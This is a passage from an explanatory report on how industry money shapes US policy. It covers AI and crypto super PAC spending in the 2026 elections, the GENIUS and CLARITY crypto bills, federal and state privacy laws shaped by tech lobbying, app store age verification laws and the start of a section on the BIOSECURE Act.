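Public First called the November results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts." That overstates its own performance, since most Republicans backed by either AI network lost in the closest races, according to a tally in Sataua's *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (2026). The same swing to the Democrats hurt both networks.

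After Bores' defeat in June, Leading the Future co-founder Josh Vlasto said only that the group would keep backing candidates who support a national framework with "strong and smart guardrails." Bores said the spending had helped make AI a bigger issue.

OpenAI's leaders had become openly doubtful about the spending before the general election. Brockman told staff that he had no plans to give Leading the Future a second $25 million, calling the matter "so much of a distraction," as Stan (2026) reported in *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation*. In early October, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that AI money in politics was clearly not working. Charles (2026), in *OpenAI CEO Admits AI Election Spending Flopped Massively*, treated this as an admission of failure. Altman spoke a month before the election, so he was judging the primaries and the public backlash, not the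 November results.

### Whether the money works through fear

A super PAC could lose many races and still influence Congress if lawmakers fear becoming its next target. White argues that much of the crypto groups' leverage comes from this fear. A crypto advocate told Mueller that Fairshake had tried to build a "mystique" to make politicians think that crossing it would end their careers. This would explain why Fairshake attacked Porter, who had no real record on crypto. It gained little in policy from her defeat, but members of Congress heard about it.

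If the theory is right, studies that link votes to money received will miss part of the effect. A senator who changes her position to avoid an attack may never receive crypto money or face crypto ads. A regression like the one Ferguson and colleagues ran on House Democrats would then count her as uninfluenced by the money.

It can also be cheap to make members of Congress fear an attack. If voters don't care about crypto, a member loses nothing by giving the industry what it wants, so even a small risk of being targeted may be enough to persuade them. Fairshake's fund of about $260 million could pay for fewer than five campaigns as large as the one against Brown, so most of the 535 members will never face one.

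Some politicians moved toward Fairshake's positions. Chris Pappas, a New Hampshire Democrat, voted against two crypto bills in 2024 and then ran for the Senate. Within eight months in 2025, his rating from Stand With Crypto, an advocacy group backed by Coinbase, rose from an F to an A. Axios reported that Brown and the Senate Democratic leader, Chuck Schumer, had also softened their positions on crypto. These politicians may have feared Fairshake, hoped for the industry's support, or changed their minds as crypto became more established.

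The defeat of the crypto bill in September 2026 is evidence against a strong form of the theory. Senate Democrats blocked the industry's top priority less than two months before an election, knowing that Fairshake had a large fund to spend. Fear of that spending did not decide how the party as a whole acted, but it could still have affected a few senators, since the others could block the bill without them.

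Researchers could test this using the election calendar, because only about a third of senators face voters every two years. If fear matters, Democrats up for re-election in 2026 should have moved toward the industry more than similar Democrats whose terms ran until 2029 or 2031, and those retiring should not have moved. Senators often become more moderate before an election, so the shift would need to be larger on crypto than on other financial issues.

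Brown's victory offers another test of whether senators softened out of fear. If they did, some should become more critical of crypto in 2027, now that Fairshake's most expensive attack has failed. They may wait, however, because Fairshake's network still has roughly $90 million. Brown must run again in 2028, and his *Thank you, and a note about what's coming* (2026) tells supporters to expect donors to spend a fortune against him. Interviews with congressional staff could also help, especially if staff can name bills or amendments their office dropped because of a possible attack.

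The AI networks are also trying to send a message to politicians. Kovacevich told Rogelberg that Leading the Future wants legislators to know it will target them if they regulate AI without the industry's input, while Public First wants them to know it will support them if they do. Threats are probably weaker in AI than in crypto because a politician who gives in to the AI industry may lose votes. In one survey, AI ranked only 29th of 39 issues in importance to voters, but it had risen faster than any other. Data centers had also become a local issue in many places. In Utah, Doug Fiefia won a state Senate race in June after openly criticizing AI super PACs and resisting White House pressure to drop his AI transparency bill.

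## Cryptocurrency law from the FTX collapse to the CLARITY Act

The crypto industry won its first major federal law in July 2025, when Congress passed the GENIUS Act on stablecoins. Fourteen months later, the Senate blocked the CLARITY Act, a broader bill that was the industry's top priority. Largely the same backers and the same president supported both bills, so comparing them helps show what a rich lobby needs besides money.

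### After FTX

FTX, one of the largest crypto exchanges, went bankrupt in November 2022 after secretly lending billions of dollars of customers' money to a trading firm that its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, also owned. Bankman-Fried had been one of the biggest donors to that year's elections and had lobbied for a bill to give the industry the regulator it preferred. The bill stalled, and many politicians gave his donations away. In June 2023 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates stocks and other investments, sued the exchanges Coinbase and Binance for operating without registering.

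These cases depended on how the law classifies a crypto token. In general, an investment is a security if people put money into a shared venture and expect to profit from someone else's work. Anyone selling securities to the public usually has to register them and publish information about the business, and an exchange that trades them must register too. Crypto companies argued that most tokens are commodities, like gold or wheat, which would put them mainly under the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), a much smaller agency than the SEC. The companies wanted Congress to write this into law and pass separate rules for stablecoins, and they wanted the SEC to drop its lawsuits.

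The industry's first big recovery came in court. In August 2023, judges ruled that the SEC had not justified rejecting a fund that would hold bitcoin, and the agency approved several such funds in January 2024.

### A House majority before the 2024 election

In May 2024 the House passed FIT21, a bill that would have moved oversight of a token from the SEC to the CFTC once no person or group controlled its network. The vote was 279 to 136, with 71 Democrats in favor and 133 against. The Biden administration opposed the bill but did not threaten a veto, and the Senate never voted on it.

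The FIT21 vote makes it harder to attribute the industry's later support in the House to the 2024 election spending. About 35% of the Democrats who voted on FIT21 supported it, and 37% supported a similar bill, the CLARITY Act, in July 2025. The share barely changed even though, between the two votes, crypto super PACs spent heavily on the general election and Sherrod Brown lost his Senate seat.

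The spending may still have had an effect. Trump's embrace of crypto probably made some Democrats more hostile to it, and the money may have offset this. The money also had some influence on the FIT21 vote, since Fairshake had already built up a large fund and attacked Katie Porter. But the industry had a bipartisan House majority while a Democrat was still president and before Brown's defeat gave other Democrats a reason to be afraid.

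### What the GENIUS Act does

A stablecoin issuer takes a customer's dollar, hands over a token, and promises to exchange the token for a dollar later. Until then, the issuer can invest the dollar and keep the interest. If customers suspect the issuer can't pay everyone, they may all try to redeem their tokens at once.

The GENIUS Act allows only subsidiaries of insured banks and other companies that qualify under federal or state rules to issue stablecoins, according to the Congressional Research Service summary in Congress Docket's *On Passage* (2025). An issuer must back every token with a dollar of cash, short-term government debt or similar safe assets, report on its reserves each month, and follow rules against money laundering. If it goes bankrupt, its token holders have priority over other creditors.

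The industry wanted legal recognition without issuers having to become banks, and the act granted it. The act also provides that an approved stablecoin is neither a security nor a commodity, which largely keeps the SEC away from it. In return, the industry accepted the reserve and reporting rules. Careful issuers already held safe reserves, so complying cost them little, and the rules could drive out weaker competitors.

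The bigger concession was a ban on issuers paying interest, which protects banks from competing with stablecoins for deposits. But the ban has a gap. Suppose a customer holds $1,000 of a stablecoin and the issuer earns $40 a year on the reserves. The issuer cannot pay the customer any of that $40, but it can share the money with a crypto exchange, which can pay the customer a "reward." Banks tried to close this gap in the CLARITY Act.

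### How GENIUS passed

The GENIUS Act failed its first Senate vote in May 2025, when Democrats who had supported it refused to let it advance. They were worried about the Trump family's planned stablecoin business and had had little time to read the final text, according to American Banker's *Stablecoin bill fails procedural vote as Democrats back out*. Senator Angela Alsobrooks, a Maryland Democrat, said new negotiations produced "many, many changes" (Fortune, 2025). The Senate passed the new version in June.

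| Vote | Result | Democrats in favor | Republicans against |
|---|---|---|---|
| FIT21, House, May 2024 | 279–136 | 71 | 3 |
| GENIUS Act, Senate, June 2025 | 68–30 | 18 | 2 |
| GENIUS Act, House, July 2025 | 308–122 | 102 | 12 |
| CLARITY Act, House, July 2025 | 294–134 | 78 | 0 |
| CLARITY Act, Senate vote to advance, September 2026 | 49–50 | 0 | 4 |

The Senate figures for GENIUS come from the Washington Examiner's *Senate passes landmark cryptocurrency bill with Democratic help* (2025), and the July 2025 House figures come from the House Republican Cloakroom's *Summary of Business for Legislative Day of July 17, 2025* (2025).

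Crypto groups had spent heavily to help elect two of the 18 Senate Democrats who voted for the bill. Fairshake's Democratic arm spent $10 million each on Ruben Gallego of Arizona and Elissa Slotkin of Michigan, according to the Washington Examiner's *Campaign cash buys Big Crypto allies on Capitol Hill* (2025). Without those two, the bill would still have had 66 votes. Replacing Brown with Bernie Moreno didn't decide the outcome either, since it changed at most one vote and the bill had eight more votes than it needed.

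Some of the other senators who voted for the bill may have feared being the next target or hoped for support. Common Dreams quoted a lawyer for crypto clients who warned that Democrats couldn't afford to alienate "a very vocal and wealthy group of donors." But this is a supporter's argument for the bill, not a senator's account of their vote.

The changes did not settle the dispute over Trump. Senator Richard Durbin objected that the bill would help the president's family enrich itself, according to Roll Call's *Senate passes stablecoin bill* (2025). The final law left the Trump family free to run a stablecoin business, and 18 Democrats still voted for it, but a year later no Democratic senator would accept a similar bargain.

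### What the new president did without Congress

The industry had made large gains before Trump signed the GENIUS Act. In his first week back in office, Trump issued an order reversing Biden's approach to crypto (Holland & Knight, 2026). The SEC dropped its case against Coinbase in February 2025. Paul Atkins, a former adviser to the industry, became the agency's chair in April, and the SEC dropped its case against Binance in May.

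Congress helped with one of these early changes by overturning a tax rule that would have made some decentralized trading platforms, which have no central operator, report their customers' transactions. The Senate passed the resolution 70 to 28, according to the Senate Periodical Press Gallery's *On the Floor*. Such a resolution needs only a simple majority in each chamber and the president's signature, so a filibuster could not stop it.

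Another rule shows how much the change of president mattered. The SEC had told banks to count crypto they held for customers as a liability on their own books, which made the business unattractive. In May 2024 both chambers of Congress voted to overturn this, but Biden vetoed the resolution. The SEC itself withdrew the rule in January 2025, three days after Trump took office.

Spending on congressional elections cannot directly explain changes at the SEC, because the president chooses its chair and Fairshake stayed out of the presidential race. Money could still have affected Trump's views. Trump called bitcoin a scam in 2021 but courted crypto donors in 2024, and crypto companies and executives gave to his campaign and inauguration. But his family also started a crypto company, World Liberty Financial, before the election, and he could win votes among crypto owners by promising to end the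 Biden administration's lawsuits against the industry. Donations, family profits and votes all became possible motives within a few months, so the timing doesn't show which mattered most.

These gains are easier to reverse than a law. PYMNTS's *Senate Voted No on Taking Crypto Seriously. What About Wall Street?* (2026) notes that the SEC and CFTC can keep writing crypto rules without Congress, but that a later administration or a court could change them. The industry wanted the CLARITY Act partly to make its gains last.

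### The CLARITY Act's path to the Senate floor

Like FIT21, the CLARITY Act would divide oversight between the SEC and the CFTC and give the CFTC the larger share. The House version classifies tokens as "digital commodities" if their value depends on a blockchain, the shared record of who owns them. The CFTC would regulate the exchanges, brokers and dealers that handle them. Critics see this as a way to escape the SEC, the stricter regulator. Ryan VanGrack, a Coinbase executive, told NPR that millions of people already invest in products without clear oversight and that this was the best chance yet to regulate them.

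The industry contributed to the bill's delays. In January 2026 the Senate Banking Committee was about to vote on a revised text when leading crypto companies withdrew their support. The committee's leaders postponed the vote within hours, according to Baker McKenzie (2026). The postponement shows how much influence the companies had over the wording, but it also delayed the bill by four months. The committee approved a new version in May by 15 votes to 9, with Gallego and Alsobrooks the only Democrats in favor, according to Roll Call's *Senate Banking approves crypto market structure bill* (2026).

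By August, Senate leaders still lacked the votes for the CLARITY Act and had little time before their summer break, so they postponed the vote until September 15. That day, the bill needed 60 votes to advance and got 49. CBS News' *Senate fails to advance Clarity Act amid Democratic concerns about crypto bill* (2026) reports that four Republicans voted against it. One of them, Thom Tillis of North Carolina, supported the bill and changed his vote only so that Republican leaders could bring it back later, according to The Contrarian's *CLARITY Act Fails in the Senate* (2026).

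### The dispute over Trump's profits

Trump made more than $1.4 billion from crypto ventures in 2025. Democrats wanted the bill to stop presidents and other officials from profiting from an industry they regulate. In January 2026 the Senate Agriculture Committee, which oversees the CFTC, rejected such an amendment along party lines.

In July, Republicans offered ethics rules that Trump had approved. The rules would expire when he left office, and only his Justice Department could enforce them, according to White. Alsobrooks called this "an unserious offer." Seven of the Senate's most pro-crypto Democrats opposed the text, Davis-Diver (2026) reported. Gallego and Tillis then drafted a compromise that would make Trump sell his crypto holdings and let state attorneys general enforce the rules, Gallego told Roll Call. The White House didn't accept it.

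A week before the vote, Tillis predicted that the bill would fail unless the White House showed some interest in closing the gap. According to *Senate Republicans say crypto bill likely to fail* (Everett, 2026), the White House said Trump had already agreed to the most comprehensive ethics provision in history. Republicans released another text the weekend before the vote, but Democrats still thought it too weak. *Crypto Darling Gillibrand’s 11th-Hour Flip-Flop Helps Block Trump Crypto Bill* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Kirsten Gillibrand, a New York Democrat and longtime ally of the industry, urged colleagues to support the bill only hours before she voted against it.

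This is good evidence that the ethics dispute was the main obstacle. People in both parties identified it before the vote, and several Democratic holdouts wanted a crypto law. But better ethics rules might not have been enough, because the seven Democrats also asked for changes on consumer protection and illicit finance. NOTUS's *Senate Punts Crypto Bill, But Regulation Fight Likely Before Midterms* adds that senators objected to exempting companies behind decentralized platforms from some anti-money-laundering duties.

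Democrats also had an electoral reason to refuse a deal. Their Senate leader, Chuck Schumer, had told them to campaign on Trump's alleged corruption, according to a crypto lobbyist cited by Fortune (2026). Voting for a bill that let Trump keep profiting from crypto would have undercut that message. A senator could sincerely object to the profits and also see the political advantage, so we can't tell from the vote which mattered more.

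### What the banks wanted

Banks lend out deposits at higher interest rates than they pay depositors. A Fortune commentary on the dispute (2026) put US banks' income from this gap at $740 billion in the previous year. If a stablecoin paid 4% and a checking account paid almost nothing, some customers would move their money. Banks would then have to offer more interest or make fewer loans.

In May, Alsobrooks and Tillis agreed on a compromise that would stop exchanges from paying customers just for holding stablecoins but allow rewards for using them. Banks still considered this too generous. On July 13, the American Bankers Association, 76 state associations and a group representing community banks called for tighter limits, according to NYDIG, a crypto firm. Their campaign focused on senators, particularly Republicans, from states with many community banks.

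The likely damage to lending is disputed. According to CryptoSlate's *CLARITY Act faces a 2 week deadline*, White House economists estimated that banning interest on stablecoins would raise total bank lending by only $2.1 billion, or about 0.02%. The economists worked for an administration that wanted the bill, and their estimate depends on how much money would leave the banks, which nobody yet knows.

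The banks probably influenced some Republican votes. Jerry Moran of Kansas and Mike Rounds of South Dakota had said they couldn't support the bill as written, partly because of stablecoin rewards. *The Big Crypto Whiff* (Davis-Diver, 2026) reports that Susan Collins of Maine was among the three Republicans who opposed it on the merits, and that all three cited concerns about community bank lending. But if all four Republicans had voted yes, the bill would still have had only 53 of the 60 votes it needed, so the banks could not have defeated it without the Democrats.

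Delay may have been the banks' greater contribution to the bill's defeat. The fight over rewards helped keep the bill in the Senate until a few weeks before an election, when Democrats had less reason to give Trump a victory. But the defeat didn't give the banks what they wanted. The GENIUS Act's ban still applies only to issuers, so exchanges may have more freedom to pay rewards than they would have had under the CLARITY Act.

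### Anger at crypto's election spending

Davis-Diver argues that the industry's spending had become a liability. In August, Senate Democrats circulated a poll in which 84% of Democratic primary voters had an unfavorable view of crypto-backed candidates. Democrats who wanted to campaign against corruption also had to worry that rivals would accuse them of taking the industry's money.

A poll that politicians share to support their own position is weak evidence of how much voters care. Senator Roger Marshall, a Kansas Republican, told Everett that nobody back home was asking about the crypto bill. Primary voters may dislike crypto money when a pollster mentions it but seldom think about it otherwise. The Democrats also seem to have had a narrower objection, since Gallego and others kept negotiating for a version they could support. Anger at the spending probably made it safer for them to refuse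 a deal they considered bad, but it doesn't explain why they considered it bad.

The industry wanted senators on the record even if the bill failed. One executive told Semafor that a vote was necessary "for the PAC funding side," meaning it would show super PACs whom to support or attack. No Democrat gave in to that pressure. Jon Ossoff of Georgia, who had voted for the GENIUS Act and faced re-election that November, didn't support the bill. Neither did Gallego or Slotkin, even though Fairshake had supported them earlier.

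### Why one bill passed and the other didn't

By Davis-Diver's count, the industry had spent more on elections by the time it lost. Its spending on the 2026 midterms had reached $206 million by mid-September, compared with $133 million on the 2024 congressional races. Other counts suggest a smaller increase or none, since White's total for 2026 is lower and CNBC's for 2024 is higher.

A senator worried about an attack had more reason to consider the money still available than the money already spent, and the available amount had hardly changed. Fairshake had about $141 million when the GENIUS Act passed, and crypto's war chest was $136 million in August 2026. A change in the size of the threat therefore doesn't explain the different results.

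The politics around the money had changed more. In June 2025 the midterms were 17 months away, Brown's defeat was recent, and the banks had won their ban on interest from issuers. By September 2026, Trump's crypto income was public, the banks were fighting the industry over rewards, and Democrats were seven weeks from an election they expected to do well in. The CLARITY Act was also a larger bill, and its more than 600 pages gave opponents more to object to. Because all these things differed at once, no one can tell from two bills how much each mattered. But the comparison fits the idea that money helps most when legislators have little reason to say no.

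The second defeat was harder to reverse because less time remained in the Congress. After the GENIUS Act failed in May 2025, its supporters had time to renegotiate and passed it about six weeks later. The CLARITY Act had not had a second Senate vote by early November 2026, and it will expire when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, according to *Does the CLARITY Act Die on January 3?* (Daodu, 2026). Its supporters would then have to start again in a Congress that Democrats control.

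## Privacy law in Congress and the states

As of early December 2026, the United States has no comprehensive federal privacy law. Congress has passed separate rules for health records, credit reports and children under 13, and 23 states have passed general privacy laws. Technology companies have had more success in the states, where their lobbyists often supplied the text of the bills, than in Congress, where no comprehensive bill has satisfied enough of the groups that could block it.

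### Three federal bills

Two disputes over a federal privacy law have recurred since 2022. Republicans and most companies want it to preempt state laws, so that businesses face one set of rules. Democrats and consumer groups want it to let individuals sue (a private right of action), because they doubt regulators will bring enough cases. Any compromise has to include both provisions, so each side must accept the one it likes least.

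The American Data Privacy and Protection Act of 2022 would have overridden most state privacy laws and let people sue in limited cases. A House committee approved it with support from both parties. Nancy Pelosi of California, then the House Speaker, objected that it would weaken her state's protections. Senator Maria Cantwell, who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, thought its enforcement was too weak. Neither chamber voted on it.

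In April 2024 Cantwell and Cathy McMorris Rodgers, the Republican chair of the House Energy and Commerce Committee, proposed the American Privacy Rights Act. The California Privacy Protection Agency, which enforces the state's privacy law, opposed the bill because it would have stopped states from adding stronger protections. The US Chamber of Commerce opposed it because the Chamber wanted fuller preemption of state laws and no private lawsuits. In June a new draft dropped the bill's civil rights protections, including rules against discrimination by algorithms. Civil rights groups, including the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, then turned against it. House Republican leaders still disliked allowing private lawsuits, and on June 27 the committee canceled its vote shortly before the session was to start.

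Zeng, Keesing and Sunderland argue in *Laboratories of Capture*, a report for the reform group Issue One, that industry lobbying sharpened these disagreements. It may have, but California's regulators and the civil rights groups had their own reasons to object. In Quinlan's *Federal privacy law highly unlikely in 2026* (2026), privacy lawyer David Saunders says some of the federal bills failed because lawmakers from California and other states opposed preemption. The 2024 bill would probably have been in trouble even without corporate lobbying against it.

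House Republicans then wrote a bill without the compromise. Their SECURE Data Act, introduced in April 2026, would override all state laws related to its provisions and would not let individuals sue over violations. At a June hearing covered in Roll Call's *Consent questions raised at data privacy bill hearing* (2026), Republicans said the bill would end a confusing patchwork of state laws. Frank Pallone, the committee's senior Democrat, said Californians would no longer be able to delete their data from all data brokers in one step. The bill was still in committee in August, according to LegiScan's *US HB8413* (2026), and like the CLARITY Act, it will expire in January.

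A narrower bill on children's privacy and safety got further, passing the House in June 2026. Law360's *House Sends Kids Online Safety Bill To Skeptical Senate* reports that key senators already opposed it because they thought it did too little to hold technology companies accountable.

### How Virginia's law became the model

The privacy bill text that companies came to prefer began in Washington State, where Microsoft is based. In 2019 legislators there introduced a bill based on European law. A Microsoft policy director marked up the final draft and crossed out sections he disliked, according to Zeng and colleagues. The bill died that April, but later bills elsewhere kept much of its structure.

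Virginia passed the first successful version in 2021. Amazon's contract lobbyist wrote the text and gave it to the sponsor, Senator David Marsden. Legislators introduced the bill on January 20, and both chambers had passed it by March 2. At a committee hearing, Marsden presented a specialist from the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, as not advocating for any industry. He said the forum had some corporate funding but did not mention that Amazon was a funder or that Amazon had referred him to the forum.

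The evidence that Amazon supplied the text of the Virginia bill is strong. Dastin, Kirkham and Kalra of Reuters obtained confidential Amazon documents and reported that the company had drafted it. In the same documents, Amazon's staff described killing or weakening privacy protections in more than three dozen bills across 25 states. That claim deserves more caution, because they were reporting to their employer and had reason to take credit for defeating bills that would have failed anyway.

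Similar bills soon appeared in other states. *Big Tech Is Pushing States to Pass Privacy Laws* (Feathers, 2021) reviewed bills, testimony and lobbying records in more than 20 states and found 14 with privacy bills built on the same framework. In Utah, a lobbyist for the State Privacy and Security Coalition, whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta, helped develop the 2022 law and sat beside its sponsor as counsel. He told the committee he hoped other states, and eventually Congress, would adopt Utah's approach.

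Shared wording shows that bills have a common source, but not who brought the text to each state. Legislators copy one another's laws without help from lobbyists, and even Virginia's text drew on the Washington bill, which drew on European law. Testimony such as Utah's is better evidence of a company's role than matching paragraphs.

Under the model, only the state attorney general can enforce the law, so consumers cannot sue, and companies may collect whatever data they need for the purposes they disclose. A recipe app could state in its privacy policy that it tracks users' reading habits to sell advertising, and then do so until a user opts out. Under a stricter law, the app could collect only what it needs to provide the recipes.

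| | Virginia, 2021 law | Maryland, 2024 law | Vermont, 2024 bill | Vermont, 2026 law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private right of action | No | No | Limited | No |
| Data a company may collect | What its disclosed purposes require | What the requested service requires | What the requested service requires | What its disclosed purposes require |
| Sale of sensitive data | With consent | Banned | Banned | With consent |

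Consumer groups rate most of these laws poorly. A scorecard by the Maryland PIRG Foundation and the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) gave nearly half of them an F (PIRG, 2024). Both groups campaign for stricter laws, so the grades measure how far each law falls short of the bill they prefer.

### What companies spent in the states

State records allow some comparisons that federal records don't. Most figures below come from Zeng and colleagues, and the Vermont figure is from VTDigger's *As Kids Code awaits action from Vermont Gov. Phil Scott* (2025).

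| State and period | Reported lobbying | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Washington, 2019 | Amazon $2.3 million, Microsoft just over $1 million | Bill died |
| Virginia, May 2019 to April 2021 | Amazon $320,000 | Amazon's text became law |
| Connecticut, 2021–22 | Amazon, Google and Meta $483,000 | Compromise became law |
| Alaska, 2022–23 | Amazon and Meta $100,000 | Stricter bill died |
| Vermont, January to early June 2025 | Six technology companies $110,000 | House postponed the bill |

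The companies spent the most in Washington state, where they did not get a law. But these totals, like federal ones, cover every issue a company lobbied on, and Amazon and Microsoft both have their headquarters in Washington and care about its taxes, roads and labor laws. Amazon's political donations in Virginia rose from $27,750 in 2016 to $277,500 in 2020, but it had also chosen the state for its second headquarters in 2018, which gave it other reasons to seek political support there.

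State lobbying is cheap. The $100,000 that Amazon and Meta together spent in Alaska would be a tiny share of their federal lobbying budgets. The legislature they lobbied had few staff, and a Microsoft executive testified there for a whole committee meeting and gave a 30-minute presentation on data privacy. This resembles what Hall and Deardorff call a subsidy, except that the legislators receiving the help had not necessarily taken the industry's side.

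In 2024, Maine legislators considered two competing privacy bills, a stricter one and a weaker one that the industry preferred. Davis (2024) found 256 lobbying reports on the stricter bill and 242 on the weaker one. Maine's reports don't record which side lobbyists took, but trade groups had written to the committee to oppose the stricter bill and support the weaker one. Both bills failed. Zeng and colleagues consider competing bills a deliberate tactic to divide supporters and overload staff. But a legislator who wanted a milder law would also introduce one, so a rival bill alone doesn't prove that lobbyists planned it.

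### Maryland and Vermont

Two legislatures passed strict privacy bills in the spring of 2024 despite heavy lobbying. Maryland's became law and Vermont's did not.

Sponsors in Maryland had tried and failed for several years to pass a privacy bill. Delegate Sara Love told Route Fifty's *‘Death by a thousand cuts’* (2024) that trade groups such as TechNet did most of the lobbying against her bill, and that Amazon and Google came forward only much later. She recalled in Priestley (2024), *Big Tech Tried to Kill My State’s Privacy Bill*, that the industry also ran advertisements, including during the Baltimore Orioles' opening game. Love said she had not seen such hard lobbying in her six years as a legislator. Governor Wes Moore signed the bill anyway, and it took effect in October 2025.

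Monique Priestley, who wrote that essay, sponsored Vermont's bill. The Vermont House passed it unanimously, with a private right of action. Six companies, including Amazon, Meta and Google, had more than 20 lobbyists at the statehouse, according to VTDigger's *Disagreement and lobbying threaten passage of Vermont’s landmark data privacy bill* (2024). Once the bill reached the Senate, well-known Vermont retailers such as Orvis and King Arthur Baking began to oppose it. The president of the Vermont Country Store asked senators to exempt more small businesses and remove the right to sue.

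Supporters of the bill had some grounds for suspecting that technology companies were behind the retailers' opposition. The Connected Commerce Council, a small-business group with funding from Amazon and Google, hired four lobbyists in Vermont that April. Miller (2024) reported in *Vermont Governor Vetoes Comprehensive Data Privacy Bill* that the group also ran Facebook and Instagram ads against the bill in the days before the governor's decision. The Vermont Chamber of Commerce complained in *Senators Listen to Vermont Businesses, Uphold Veto on Data Privacy* that politicians had dismissed local firms as misinformed or influenced by big technology companies.

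The retailers did have interests of their own. They could still fear the cost of defending themselves in court even if they were able to comply with Vermont's law, as the attorney general's office said several could because they already followed other states' privacy laws. That fear should have been weaker by the end, because the final bill largely limited the right to sue to cases against large companies that misused sensitive data, according to EPIC's *Vermont Senate Sustains Governor’s Veto of Vermont Privacy Act*.

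Governor Phil Scott, a Republican, vetoed the bill on June 13. He objected to the private right of action, to broad definitions that he thought would burden smaller businesses, and to a section on children's online safety. Supporters needed 20 votes in the 30-member Senate to override the veto and fell short.

Campaign donations are a poor explanation for Scott's veto. The Tech Oversight Project's *Gov. Phil Scott’s Ties to Big Tech Preceded His Veto* (2024) identified about $3,200 in donations from lobbyists for Amazon, Meta and a Vermont technology association, roughly 1% of the $300,000 Scott had raised. The advocacy group also counted over $1 million in Vermont spending by technology companies and their associations since the 2019–2020 session. That spending is a more plausible source of influence, though Scott could have reached the same view after hearing from Vermont shop owners.

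The clearest difference between the two bills is the private right of action, which lets individuals sue. Maryland adopted tough limits on collecting data but left enforcement to the state, while Vermont tried to combine tough limits with a right to sue. The comparison suggests that a right to sue is harder to pass than strict rules, perhaps because it unites local firms with technology companies in opposition. But Maryland also had a Democratic governor, Wes Moore, and it passed its children's safety rules in a separate bill, so he could sign one without the other.

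Vermont got a privacy law two years later. In 2025 senators replaced a strict new bill with a weaker text that the state's chamber of commerce supported, and House members held it over while they looked for a compromise. Scott signed the result on June 16, 2026. It covers a lot of companies and data but has no private right of action, so individuals cannot sue to enforce it. Legislators added a statement that they will consider adding that right if the attorney general lacks the money to enforce the law. EPIC and Consumer Reports had urged a no vote, according to EPIC's *Vermont Governor Signs Data Privacy Bill* (2026). The Future of Privacy Forum's *Perseverance Pays Off for Vermont Privacy Efforts* (2026) called the law one of the broadest of its kind in the country.

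### What an early model bill can achieve

A company that offers the first workable text also gains influence in other states, because each state that adopts the text makes it look more normal, and legislators elsewhere then need a reason to depart from it. During Vermont's 2024 debate, Kesha Ram Hinsdale, who chaired the Senate committee handling the bill, worried about anything that "veers from the norm in most states." Governor Scott told legislators to consider a law more like Connecticut's. The sponsor of Connecticut's law had negotiated it as a compromise with the State Privacy and Security Coalition after two stricter bills failed.

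The state laws have also served as a precedent in Congress. The drafters of the SECURE Data Act defended leaving out private lawsuits by noting that the "so-called consensus framework" in the states has none either, according to *SECURE Data Act analysis of the new federal privacy bill* by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Companies had helped build that consensus state by state, and Republicans could then cite it as a neutral starting point. No federal law has resulted so far, and the two earlier bipartisan bills included a right to sue even though Virginia's law already existed.

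States have also changed the model over time. Connecticut strengthened its law in 2023, 2025 and 2026, and Vermont copied many of the additions. Virginia has added restrictions as well. The lack of a private right of action has lasted better than the model's other features. Companies probably value it most, because a single class action can cost more than years of dealing with an attorney general's office.

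Without Amazon's draft, Virginia might have passed a stricter law, perhaps modeled on California's, or no law at all. If the alternative was no law, residents gained some rights from a bill that a company wrote to protect itself. Consumer Reports made a similar comparison in Connecticut, where it supported the 2022 law only to prevent a weaker one.

### Age checks in app stores

The largest companies have lobbied against each other on children's safety. Many legislators want social media companies to check their users' ages. Meta, which owns Instagram and Facebook, argued that app stores should do it instead, since parents could then approve every download in one place. Apple and Google, which run the two main stores, opposed the idea because they said it would force them to collect sensitive information from everyone and share ages with developers that did not need them. Google publicly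 accused Meta of trying to offload its own responsibilities.

Utah passed the first such law in March 2025, and Texas and Louisiana followed within months. Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook, phoned Governor Greg Abbott of Texas to ask him to change or veto the bill, but Abbott signed it. California passed a milder version that year, with support from Meta and Google. It has parents enter a child's age when they set up a device, and apps then receive an age range.

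The Texas law requires app stores to verify every user's age and get a parent's consent before anyone under 18 downloads an app or makes an in-app purchase. Developers must rate their apps for four age groups. The law was due to take effect on January 1, 2026, but Judge Robert Pitman blocked it in December on free speech grounds, comparing it to making every bookstore check customers' ages at the door. The Fifth Circuit appeals court let Texas enforce it from late May while the case continued. On July 6 the Supreme Court declined to intervene and gave no reason (Cobler and Nguyen, 2026, *Supreme Court lets Texas app age verification law stay in effect*). Neither order settled whether the law is constitutional, and the Fifth Circuit scheduled a hearing for early August. The similar laws in Utah and Louisiana had not yet taken effect in July.

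A company that expects to be regulated has an obvious reason to want the duty placed on a rival. Meta could support child safety and offer legislators a specific bill, while Apple and Google had to argue against one. The states also adopted the arrangement Meta wanted, which is better evidence of its influence than the passage of a child safety law of some kind would be. But legislators had a practical reason to like that arrangement, because a state can supervise two app stores more easily than thousands of apps.

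Meta's gain is also smaller than it appears. Once an app store notifies Instagram that a user is 14, Meta can no longer claim not to know the user's age. The laws also don't stop states from regulating social media directly, as Vermont did in 2025 with a law on how platforms design their services for minors. The tactic also creates opponents with as much money as Meta. Apple and Google could not stop the Texas bill in the legislature, but a trade association that represents both sued and kept the law from taking effect for nearly five months.

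## Biotechnology: Chinese contractors, drug prices and DNA orders

In 2025 Congress restricted federal dealings with some Chinese biotechnology companies and exempted more rare-disease drugs from Medicare price negotiation. It has not required companies that sell synthetic DNA to check their orders, although several large sellers have asked it to. Money alone can't explain these results, since the DNA bills have rich supporters and almost no public opponents.

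### WuXi AppTec and the BIOSECURE Act

Many American drug companies pay contractors to develop and manufacture their products. One of the largest is WuXi AppTec, a Chinese company. US customers provided 62% of its revenue, or about $1.5 billion, in the first half of 2024, according to Fierce Pharma's *With BIOSECURE Act looming, WuXi AppTec shows declining revenue*.

In January 2024, House members introduced the BIOSECURE Act, which would stop federal agencies from buying equipment and services from WuXi and several other Chinese companies they considered a national security risk. It would also stop agencies from contracting with anyone who used that equipment or those services to carry out a federal contract, so a drug company might have to choose between its Chinese manufacturer and its government sales.

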